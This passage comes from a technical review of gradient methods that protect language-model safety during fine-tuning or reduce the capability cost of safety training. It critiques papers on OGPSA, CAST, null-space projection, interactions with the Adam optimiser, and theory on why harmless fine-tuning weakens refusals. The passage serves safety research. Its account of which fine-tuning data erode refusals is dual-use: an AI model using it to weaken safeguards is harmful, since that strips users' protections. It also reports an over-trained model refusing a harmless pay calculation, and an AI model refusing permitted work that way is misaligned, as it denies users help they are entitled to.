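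| FW-SSR | Depends on λ and the lengths of the gradients | 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, with repeats | The original model's activations at each step, and separate gradients every 20 steps |

A direct comparison under equal tuning would be more useful, but Kim and colleagues (October 2026) discuss SafeGrad and SPF without testing either. They test mixing on harmless data by fine-tuning six models on mathematics problems. The table gives the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, so lower is better.

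| Model | No defence | Mixing | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 13.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

Mixing safety data into the task data helped all four Llama models but left Qwen and Gemma less safe than they were with no defence. This baseline was again not fully tuned, because the amount of safety data was always 10% of the task data.

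WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues' own method, rotates each weight matrix into the principal directions of its inputs on safety examples, then freezes the 10% of rotated weights with the largest safety gradients. It doesn't measure conflict, because it chooses these weights without using the customer's gradient.

On Llama-2-7B, freezing weights by the same rule without the rotation cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, while accuracy fell from 41.2% to 40.4%. Adding the rotation lowered the attack success rate to 6.9% and accuracy to 39.0%. Freezing only 1% of the rotated weights gave a similar attack success rate of 6.8%. Choosing the weights once before training, from safety gradients alone, can therefore provide considerable protection when fine-tuning on harmless data. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether checking for conflict at every step would add to this protection.

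## Where can safety training be added at least cost to capability?

When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, safety is the target objective and general capability is the protected one. These roles are reversed in customer fine-tuning. Safety training often makes the model safer but worse at mathematics, factual questions or following instructions. Researchers call this loss of capability the alignment tax. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) uses the term more broadly, to include researchers' time, computing costs and delays before release. Gradient methods mostly address the loss of performance, which is the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

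The capability lost to safety training varies a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported minimal losses on public language tests. More recent papers, such as *SAVeR²* (2026), study models that reason at length before answering, and call the drop in these models' reasoning performance a "safety tax".

Some of the capability lost in safety training may come from how the safety examples are written. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites them to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one safety dataset and 21.2% with another. Conflict between safety and capability gradients could therefore be partly due to a writing style that is unfamiliar to the model.

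*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax geometrically, treating safety as a unit vector in the model's internal representations and capabilities as a subspace. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the safety vector's projection onto that subspace. A change of fixed size that affects no capability can achieve at most √(1 - τ) of the maximum safety gain, which is 99% at τ = 0.02 and 71% at τ = 0.5.

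However, squaring the projection discards its sign. If the safety direction points the same way as a capability direction, τ is 1, the highest possible rate, even though moving in that direction improves both safety and the capability.

### OGPSA

OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment) comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. It protects capability by repeating these steps:

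1. At regular intervals, compute one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful answers. Each set has 200 examples, from which the method draws small batches.
2. Use the Gram-Schmidt procedure to turn the two gradients into perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, each of length 1.
3. At every training step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with g - (g · u₁)u₁ - (g · u₂)u₂.

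A small step along the new gradient leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. The rule is the same whether the gradients agree or conflict, as are Young's tax rate and OGD's projection.

Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They used supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate the refusals, and preference training (DPO), which makes a refusal more likely relative to an unsafe answer. They also tried the two methods in sequence. The table gives scores for resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) and following instructions (IFEval), and higher is better on both.

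| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | Llama-3.1-8B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Supervised | 90.5 | 57.3 | 97.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised with OGPSA | 87.4 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 60.3 |
| Preference | 63.6 | 63.2 | 97.7 | 41.2 |
| Preference with OGPSA | 72.6 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 63.8 |
| Both in sequence | 95.5 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 43.3 |
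| Both with OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 57.7 |

OGPSA preserved instruction following better in every case. Resistance to jailbreaks was always weaker on Llama, but it improved in two of the three cases on Qwen. The theory doesn't explain the improvement on Qwen, because projection can only reduce first-order progress on the safety loss. The results have no error bars, so some differences may be noise.

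The paper's headline figure is an average gain over ten tests, which OGPSA raised from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen after both kinds of training. This figure averages the percentage change in each score, so a small change in a very low score can dominate it. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accounts for 86% of the improvement, because accuracy was 0.5% without OGPSA and 3.0% with it (the original model scored 3.3%). On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. The instruction-following scores are better evidence that OGPSA works.

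It is also unclear what the reference gradients protect. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems, Qwen's SimpleQA accuracy after supervised training was 3.4%, compared with 3.6% with the usual references and 0.8% without OGPSA. It seems odd that mathematics problems would protect factual knowledge. One possible explanation is that the training data contained only refusals, and any reference data with real answers helps stop the model from refusing everything.

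The directions need regular updating. When they were computed only once, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.0% and the instruction-following score was 58.0, close to the results without OGPSA.

Mixing 10,000 general examples into the supervised training did worse than OGPSA on Qwen, scoring 70.4 for jailbreaks and 53.4 for instruction following. It also took just over four hours, while OGPSA took just under three. But the instruction-following score was even lower than with safety training alone, so this was probably a poor mixture. Gradient Projection Memory, a method from continual learning, came within about a point of OGPSA on both measures, though its SimpleQA accuracy was only 1.1%. Sun and colleagues leave it to future work to measure gradient conflict and to test baselines that use the same amount of computation.

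### Projection in reinforcement learning

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use reinforcement learning to reward the model for safe responses. Their method, NSPO, records each layer's inputs on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and restricts safety updates to directions in which those inputs have almost no component. As in the linear-layer argument from continual learning, this nearly preserves each layer's outputs on the examples.

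On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests from one benchmark fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on competition mathematics problems stayed at about 75%. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the instruction-following score fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

Niu and colleagues also compared projection with a KL penalty. Without either, the model became safe but lost much of its general capability. The penalty preserved capability but severely weakened safety, whereas projection preserved both. They describe only one penalty strength, so a better-tuned penalty might have done as well. Using 2,000 general examples for projection instead of 500 protected capability better but made the model less safe, because it left fewer directions free for the safety update.

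### How CAST scores attention heads

OGPSA and NSPO restrict update directions. Another approach is to choose which modules to train. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Its method, CAST (Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning), scores each head before training.

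The first part of the score measures gradient conflict. CAST computes one gradient from refusals to 500 harmful prompts and another from correct answers to 500 MMLU questions. For each head, the conflict score is

O = (1 - cosine) / 2

so it is 0 for aligned gradients, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposed ones.

The second part measures sensitivity. CAST switches the head off and records how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change, in either direction. It ranks the heads by each change, on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

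S = exp(capability rank - safety rank)

The final score is C = O × S. Suppose one head has perpendicular gradients, and switching it off affects capability more than any other head and refusals less than any other. Its score is 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36. A second head has exactly opposed gradients, but switching it off affects capability least and refusals most, so its score is 1 × 0.37 = 0.37. CAST would select the second head for training over the first, even though the second head's gradients conflict as much as possible.

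The published averages don't quite fit the formula for S. In all three models, they closely match the average S would have if it were the exponential of a single rank spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every S would then be between 1 and 2.72, so sensitivity could raise a head's score but never lower it. In the example, the second head would score 1 instead of 0.37, still below the first.

Cai and colleagues sort the attention heads by C into four equal groups and train only one group, using LoRA on the query matrices. They train on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones.

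### Low-scoring heads compared with random heads

In the table, capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, a common-sense test and two mathematics tests. Safety is the average defence success rate on three sets of harmful prompts. Full training updates the query matrices of all heads, and random training updates those of a randomly chosen quarter of the heads.

| Heads trained | Llama capability | Llama safety | Qwen capability | Qwen safety | Mistral capability | Mistral safety |
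|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

Training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads preserved the most capability in all three models. But most of the improvement over full training came from training fewer heads, regardless of which ones. Training random heads achieved 86% of the improvement on Llama, 88% on Qwen and 74% on Mistral. Training the lowest-scoring heads preserved only 1.7 to 3.5 points more capability than training random heads, and made Llama and Mistral slightly less safe. Part of the preserved capability also came from doing less safety training, since full training made Qwen much safer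 than training any quarter of the heads did, and made Mistral about eight points safer than training the lowest-scoring quarter.

Another of Cai and colleagues' experiments on Llama casts doubt on their conclusion that the damage comes mainly from a small group of high-scoring heads. Capability was 56.0 when they trained every head except the highest-scoring quarter, and 57.8 when they trained every head except the lowest-scoring quarter. Safety was about 95 in both cases. If the high-scoring heads caused most of the damage, leaving them out should have helped far more than leaving out the low-scoring ones. Training the remaining quarter as well reduced capability to 36.8 in either case.

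The pattern on Qwen is also strange. Capability was 54.8, 53.0, 53.9 and 73.3, from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. A random quarter should contain a mixture of all four groups, yet its capability was 70.5, close to that of the best group.

Most of these differences come from the mathematics tests. Full training barely changed Qwen's MMLU accuracy (68.6% to 67.8%), but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 91.0% to 24.2%. Cai and colleagues found that fully trained models often skipped the reasoning steps and gave only a number, or refused to answer. In one example, the model refused to work out a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The model may still be able to do the arithmetic but have learned to give short answers. Such a change could appear quite suddenly, which might explain Qwen's results.

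### What the gradient score adds

Cai and colleagues also measure how much capability a model loses for each point of safety it gains. Across the four groups, the correlation between the average C and this ratio was 0.95 on Llama, 0.73 on Qwen and 0.95 on Mistral. These correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only four data points. If there were no relationship and the data were normally distributed, a correlation at least as strong as 0.73, in either direction, would occur 27% of the time.

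They argue that neither gradient conflict nor sensitivity is reliable on its own. The table shows how each score correlates with the overall loss of capability and with the drop in MMLU accuracy alone.

| Score | Llama, overall | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, overall | Qwen, MMLU | Mistral, overall | Mistral, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict (O) | 0.96 | -0.13 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
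| Sensitivity (S) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.46 | -0.10 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Product (C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The product is clearly better at predicting the drop in MMLU performance, though CAST uses MMLU questions to compute the scores. Gradient conflict alone predicted the overall loss of capability just as well on Llama.

A developer mainly needs to know which heads to train, and gradient conflict alone identified them about as well as the product did. The next table compares the quarter of heads that each score ranks lowest.

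| Score used to choose heads | Llama capability | Llama safety | Qwen capability | Qwen safety | Mistral capability | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict (O) | 60.5 | 94.5 | 73.8 | 76.4 | 33.1 | 68.0 |
| Sensitivity (S) | 60.2 | 94.1 | 53.6 | 80.1 | 32.6 | 65.1 |
| Product (C) | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

The product was better on Qwen, where it gave five points more safety for about the same capability. Gradient conflict alone was slightly better on Mistral. (The Mistral results for sensitivity and the product agree almost to the last digit on all seven tests, which may be a reporting error.)

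Measuring sensitivity also takes far longer than computing gradients. Testing one head with 100 examples takes about 67 seconds on a high-end GPU, so testing all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 19 hours. The same backward passes can produce the gradients for all heads.

The size of a head's gradient can also help in choosing which heads to train, but cosines ignore it. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks heads by the size of the target gradient alone. Training the top half gave better results than training the bottom half in every comparison, and usually better results than training a random half. Training a head with a low CAST score may do little harm to capability simply because it has little effect of any kind.

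### Adding PCGrad

Cai and colleagues also combined CAST with PCGrad, using the MMLU questions to compute the capability gradient. In the table, the gap is the capability of models trained on the lowest-scoring heads minus that of models trained on the highest-scoring heads.

| Model | Gap without PCGrad | Gap with PCGrad | Capability, all heads without PCGrad | Capability, all heads with PCGrad |
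|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.3 | 2.8 | 36.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen | 18.5 | 18.5 | 49.9 | 74.1 |
| Mistral | 13.3 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 38.6 |

They take the remaining gap as evidence that CAST detects something that correcting gradients can't replace. This fits the Qwen results, but with PCGrad the gap roughly halved on Llama and almost disappeared on Mistral, so the choice of heads mattered much less in those two models.

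PCGrad also recovered a lot of capability in full training. On Llama, it recovered 23 points and reduced safety by less than one point, but it reduced safety by 12 points on Qwen and 14 on Mistral.

Some of the recovery may come from training on the MMLU questions rather than from removing conflict. After full training with PCGrad, Mistral's MMLU accuracy was 53.1%, above the original model's 47.0%, which suggests that the update included the capability gradient. Adding the same questions to the safety data without PCGrad would have been a useful control.

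### How stable is the map?

Cai and colleagues recomputed the scores with only 100 MMLU questions and describe the method as robust to this change. The Llama results support this claim, with capability rising steadily from 55.6 in the highest-scoring group to 63.2 in the lowest. On Qwen, however, the highest-scoring group's capability was 73.9, compared with 54.8 when 500 questions were used. This was almost the same as the lowest-scoring group's 74.7, and the highest-scoring group was much safer (84.6 compared with 75.8). Small samples make sensitivity hard to measure, because accuracy on 100 questions can change only in steps of one point and many heads may have the same score.

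Replacing MMLU with 100 school mathematics problems changed the map further. The table shows average capability after training each group.

| Model | Highest scores | Second group | Third group | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 59.4 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen | 73.1 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 72.6 |

On Llama, the supposedly safest group of heads to train was now the worst. Cai and colleagues suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, because other heads can compensate. If so, CAST would underestimate the importance of heads used in reasoning. A developer would need to know in advance which capabilities to protect, and a map based on one capability might not protect another.

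The main experiments train only query matrices, so they don't show where in the whole model safety can be added with the least loss of capability. When Cai and colleagues trained the key and value matrices instead, Llama's capability was 45.6 with the low-scoring groups, 19.0 with the high-scoring groups and 24.4 with all of them. The choice of heads mattered more than it did for query matrices, but even the best choice reduced capability far more than training query matrices did. On Mistral, training all the key and value matrices preserved more capability than training the low-scoring groups (32.8 compared with 24.3), but safety was lower (61.8 compared with 75.3). Cai and colleagues mention only preliminary results for the MLP blocks.

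CAST also worked on Qwen3-30B, a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Capability fell from 73.1 to 71.7 when training updated the low-scoring heads, to 68.6 with the high-scoring heads and to 66.9 with all heads. Safety rose from 77.9 to between 84.9 and 86.6. The test didn't include a group of randomly chosen heads, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right ones.

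## Why can an update that passes the gradient check still do harm?

A gradient check assumes that the optimiser moves the weights in the approved direction, that the protected gradient is large enough to measure, and that neither gradient changes much during the update. Any of these assumptions can fail, even if the reference data are perfect.

### Adam can undo a projection

Developers usually train language models with Adam, or its variant AdamW, instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients, called momentum, and a running average v of their squares. It then changes the weight by

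-η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.)

Suppose the target gradient is (2, 4) and the protected gradient is (1, -3). Their dot product is -10, and projection changes the target gradient to (3, 1), which is perpendicular to the protected gradient. Adam's first step divides each component of the gradient by its absolute value, which leaves only the signs. Adam therefore subtracts the learning rate times (1, 1), and the protected loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit of learning rate. Adam would have taken the same step without the projection, because (2, 4) has the same signs as (3, 1).

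The projected gradient was safe only because the first weight's contribution of 3 cancelled the second weight's contribution of -3. Scaling the two weights' updates differently breaks this cancellation. *MAdam* (2026) explains that such scaling is harmless when a step follows a single loss's own gradient, because that loss still can't rise at first order. With several losses, the combined direction differs from each loss's gradient, so scaling can reverse the first-order effect on one of them. In the paper's synthetic two-task example, Adam raised a loss that the combined gradient would have lowered.

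Early tests of projection in continual learning didn't reveal the problem because they used plain gradient descent, according to *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023). An agent that learned three games in sequence with projected gradients and Adam suffered catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, the paper projects Adam's output instead of the gradients.

Chavan and colleagues compared the two orders when they tested Subspace Tuning on a model with 0.5 billion weights. Without protection, 98% of the weight change fell in protected directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 13.0. Projecting the gradient before Adam left 69% of the change in those directions but still prevented most of the damage, with the loss rising by 0.72. Projecting the finished step left none of the change in those directions, and the loss rose by 0.13.

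Projecting the finished step safeguards the protected loss but can raise the target loss. If the target gradient is (2, 4) and the protected gradient is (-2, -3), Adam's first step is again along (1, 1). Removing the component along the protected gradient leaves about (0.23, -0.15). Stepping in the opposite direction to this vector raises the target loss at a rate of about 0.15.

*Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* traces the mismatch to geometry: the gradients are compared in ordinary coordinates, but Adam moves the weights in rescaled ones. Ignoring momentum, the comparison can include the scaling. If D is Adam's scaling for each weight, a is the target gradient and b is the protected gradient, the step becomes

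D(a - kb), where k = (b · Da) / (b · Db)

This update has a dot product of zero with b and never raises the target loss at first order. In the example, it is about (-0.18, 0.12), which lowers the target loss at a rate of 0.12.

### Partial protection can cancel out

Some continual learning methods remove only a share α of the gradient along protected directions. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* that Adam can cancel this reduction. Suppose the protected direction is a single weight and α is 0.5. The method halves that weight's gradient, which eventually halves both m, Adam's running average of the gradient, and √v, the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. Adam's step is proportional to m/√v, which doesn't change, so the weight moves as fast as it would have without protection.

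For more general directions, the simplified model predicts that the effective learning rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 - α). With α at 0.5, the predicted factor is 2 and the measured factor was 2.14.

Their remedy uses the projected gradient for m and the original gradient for v. They tested all four combinations of projected and original gradients for m and v on a model with 256 million weights, trained on eight text domains in sequence. Lower scores mean less forgetting.

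| Gradient used for m | Gradient used for v | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12.6 |
| Original | Projected | 12.1 |
| Projected | Projected | 11.0 |
| Projected | Original | 9.1 |

The usual practice of using the projected gradient for both achieved less than half of the available improvement, and almost none when the domains overlapped more. Projection methods such as OGD and GPM scored between 12.5 and 12.8, compared with 13.2 for no protection.

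In that harder test, the remedy alone made forgetting worse, raising the score to 14.1. The score fell to 9.4 only when Hu and colleagues also weakened the projection as the new gradient overlapped more with the protected directions. The optimiser is therefore only part of the explanation, as they acknowledge.

### What can break a sign mask

A sign mask keeps only the entries of the target gradient that have the same sign as the protected gradient. Adam's scaling multiplies each entry by a positive number, so the signs still match and the update still passes the gradient check. For example, with target gradient (2, 4) and protected gradient (1, -3), the mask leaves (2, 0). Adam's first step rescales this to (1, 0), and descending along that direction lowers the protected loss at a rate of 1.

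Momentum can break the guarantee because its running average, m, includes gradients from earlier steps. Suppose the average for the second weight reached 1 while the two gradients' entries for that weight still had the same sign. The mask now sets the weight's new gradient entry to zero, but with the usual decay factor of 0.9, the average only falls to 0.9, so the weight keeps moving. If the protected gradient's entry for that weight is -3, this movement raises the protected loss at a rate of 2.7, before scaling.

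Projections that respond to each new conflict have the same problem, but projecting gradients out of a fixed subspace avoids it if training starts with no momentum. The projected gradients have no component in the subspace, so their average has none either. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) relies on this argument but acknowledges that Adam's scaling and finite steps still cause errors.

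AdamW's weight decay also shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those the mask was supposed to leave unchanged. If a weight is 2, the decay strength is 0.1 and the protected loss's gradient for that weight is -3, the decay raises the protected loss at a rate of 0.6 per unit of learning rate. Masking the complete step, after momentum, scaling and decay, restores the first-order guarantee. MUDMAN, the unlearning method that uses a sign mask, avoids these problems by subtracting the masked update directly from the weights.

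### When the protected gradient is close to zero

As in unlearning, the gradient of the protected objective tends to be close to zero in a well-trained model, so batch noise can hide its sign. If a weight's true gradient entry is a tenth of the standard deviation of the batch noise, its measured sign is correct only 54% of the time, assuming Gaussian noise. Averaging 100 batches raises this to 84%. If the true entry then shrinks by another factor of ten, reaching the same accuracy takes 10,000 batches. When the true gradient is zero, a sign mask discards about half of the weights at random, which slows progress on the target objective without identifying what needs protection.

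A step can also do harm where the gradient is zero. At a minimum of the protected loss, a small step d still raises that loss by about ½ dᵀHd, where H is the curvature matrix, as in the derivation of the inverse-curvature step.

The damage from one step is tiny, but it accumulates quickly. If the curvature along the step is 4 and each step has length 0.01, the first step raises the loss by 0.0002. A hundred steps in the same direction raise it by 2, which is 10,000 times as much. The protected gradient is no longer zero after the first step, so the check can detect the conflict if it is repeated at every step, but not if it is made only at the start.

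### How training can turn towards harm

Even if the first step has no effect on safety at any order, later steps may turn in a harmful direction. Consider a model with two weights, x and y, that both start at zero:

fine-tuning loss = -x - 0.5xy

safety loss = 4y²

At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is (-1, 0), so the first step changes only x, which doesn't affect the safety loss. The safety gradient is (0, 0), so the two gradients don't conflict. But at later points the fine-tuning gradient is (-1 - 0.5y, -0.5x), so as x grows, training starts to increase y too.

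Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, with very small steps. At first x is about t, so y grows at a rate of about 0.5t and reaches about 0.25t². The safety loss is then about 4 × (0.25t²)² = 0.25t⁴. The exact values stay close to this for a while:

| t | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 4.7 |

The next table compares two kinds of protection after ten larger steps, with a learning rate of 0.1.

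| Protection | y | Safety loss | Fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the start | 0.23 | 0.21 | -1.15 |
| Projection at every step | 0.005 | 0.0001 | -1.00 |

The single check never triggers a projection, because the dot product at the start is zero, so the result is the same as with no protection. Repeated projection doesn't change the first two steps either, because the safety gradient is zero as long as y is zero. The second step raises y to 0.005. At the third step, the fine-tuning gradient is (-1.0025, -0.1) and the safety gradient is (0, 0.04). These conflict, so projection sets the second entry of the fine-tuning gradient to zero and y stays at 0.005. A smaller learning rate would stop y even sooner.

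Here the check depends on measuring a safety gradient of only 0.04. If the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, the measured sign would be wrong almost half the time. The check would become fairly reliable only when y reached about 0.05, where the safety loss is 0.01.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the same mechanism explains why harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals. Let F be the Fisher information on safety data at the starting weights, g the fine-tuning gradient there, and G the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

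1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions contain nearly all of the Fisher information, and each of them has a value of at least λ.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along those directions. If P is the projection onto them, ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for some small ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training moves the weights, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards those directions: ‖F^½PGg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

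The two-weight example satisfies all three. The Fisher information is 8 along y and 0 along x, the initial gradient has no y component, and γ is √2.

Under these conditions, the weights provably drift into the sensitive directions at a rate that grows with time. The distance they drift, weighted by Fisher information, is at least ½γt², minus an error of order t³ and a term for any initial overlap. The safety loss is about half the square of this distance, or γ²t⁴/8. When γ = √2, this equals the 0.25t⁴ in the example.

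The starting model is assumed to be optimal, meaning that its output probabilities on the safety data exactly match the ideal ones. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption, that the safety loss rises at least as fast as the Fisher information predicts, up to a third-order error. The weaker assumption still requires the safety gradient to be zero, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower the safety loss. Real models may not meet this requirement, and if the gradient is nonzero, fine-tuning can improve or damage safety at first order.

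The fourth-power result also doesn't follow from the three conditions alone. The error term in its proof is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If the safety loss in the example is changed to 4(y - 0.25x²)², all three conditions still hold with the same values, and y still grows as 0.25t². But the new safety loss is zero along the curve y = 0.25x², which training follows closely, so at t = 1 the loss is about 0.001 instead of 0.26, and it grows with the eighth power of t. Another appendix adds a limit on how fast the sensitive directions rotate, but its proof has the same error term.

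### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested whether the Fisher information is low-rank and whether it helps identify dangerous fine-tuning data. They didn't measure fourth-power growth. They consider the curvature needed for the third condition too computationally intensive to calculate.

Researchers estimated the Fisher information of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B from 100 safe responses, after compressing each module's gradient to 4,096 numbers. In every module, a few directions had much more Fisher information than the rest. Part of this concentration is automatic. If each response contributes one gradient, at most 100 directions can have any Fisher information, but that limit doesn't explain the steep decline within those 100.

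They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, where Δw is the total change in the weights. This is twice the second-order estimate of the damage to safety. Another model rated the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), with these average results:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
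|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

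With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the harmful answers and both kinds of bad advice from the three ordinary datasets. It didn't clearly separate the selected instructions from the ordinary datasets, although they did about as much harm as the bad advice. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions that the original Fisher information doesn't cover.

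The score is also less useful as a warning than claimed. Computing it requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can do so before testing the model's behaviour but not before training. Although the ordinary datasets had low overlap, the mathematics data among them raised Qwen's harmfulness almost as much as the selected instructions did.

They conclude that some loss of safety is unavoidable, but Llama's harmfulness didn't rise at all after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics.

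Other evidence on the three conditions is mixed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also finds that the Fisher information for safety is concentrated in a few directions, more so than for general usefulness. But safety training made this Fisher information much smaller and flatter overall, and harmless fine-tuning then increased it again in the last MLP layers. A map of sensitive directions made before fine-tuning could therefore go out of date. By contrast, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026), which repairs safety with an inverse-curvature update, found that fine-tuning barely changed the shape of the loss on harmful content.

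Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models and found that the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. This particularly challenges the second condition. If safety shares its directions with general learning, ordinary fine-tuning may overlap with those directions from the first step, and curvature isn't needed to explain the damage.

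*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that harmless fine-tuning gradually moves the weights towards dangerous directions. This fits the theory, but a small, constant overlap would also produce a gradual drift. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure whether the drift grows with t or with t².

### Can first-order defences stop the drift?

Springer and colleagues' theorem describes unprotected gradient descent, so it doesn't support their broader claims that the drift is "invisible to all existing defenses" and that first-order methods address only the start of training. They make an exception for continuously updated projections, which includes SafeGrad because it measures the safety gradient again at every step. They didn't test SafeGrad or any other defence.

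A projection against a fixed subspace can do harm if the sensitive directions rotate during training. In the original example, blocking every change in y keeps the safety loss at zero, even though the blocked direction is never updated. With the modified loss, 4(y - 0.25x²)², the same rule holds y at zero while x grows. The safety loss then rises as 0.25t⁴, whereas unprotected training would have kept it close to zero. Recomputing the safety gradient after x had moved would reveal this conflict.

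Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, present the same framework in the later abstract of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They still say they prove fourth-power growth, but they call the three conditions sufficient for damage and conclude only that "static first-order protection can fail". The examples support this narrower conclusion.

Repeated checks still can't prevent harm from curvature within a single step. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at ICML 2026, measured this effect in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The model was fine-tuned on mixtures with different shares of narrow data, then trained again on pre-training data. At each step of this later training, the change in the fine-tuning loss was split into a first-order term and a curvature term.

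As the share of narrow data rose, the curvature term became more important and the protected loss became sharper along the direction of the later updates. Because of this curvature, those updates could erase the fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients didn't conflict. The third condition concerns the curvature of the target loss, however, so the study doesn't test it directly.

Smaller steps reduce the harm from curvature. Halving the learning rate cuts the curvature term at each step to a quarter, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total falls by about half.

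Predicting the damage over a whole run is harder. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used a second-order expansion to predict the pre-training loss of models after fine-tuning on code. The predictions were close at small fine-tuning learning rates but usually too high, and they became less accurate as the learning rate or the amount of pre-training data increased. For a model pre-trained on a lot of data, this method may be more useful as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as a forecast.

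## Does protection extend beyond the reference data?

A gradient check constrains only the losses that the reference data measure, even if it is accurate and repeated at every step. When the target gradient a conflicts with the protected gradient b, projection adds kb to a, where k is positive. For another loss with gradient c, this changes the step's progress from a · c to a · c + k(b · c). Projection therefore helps an unmeasured behaviour only to the extent that its gradient aligns with b.

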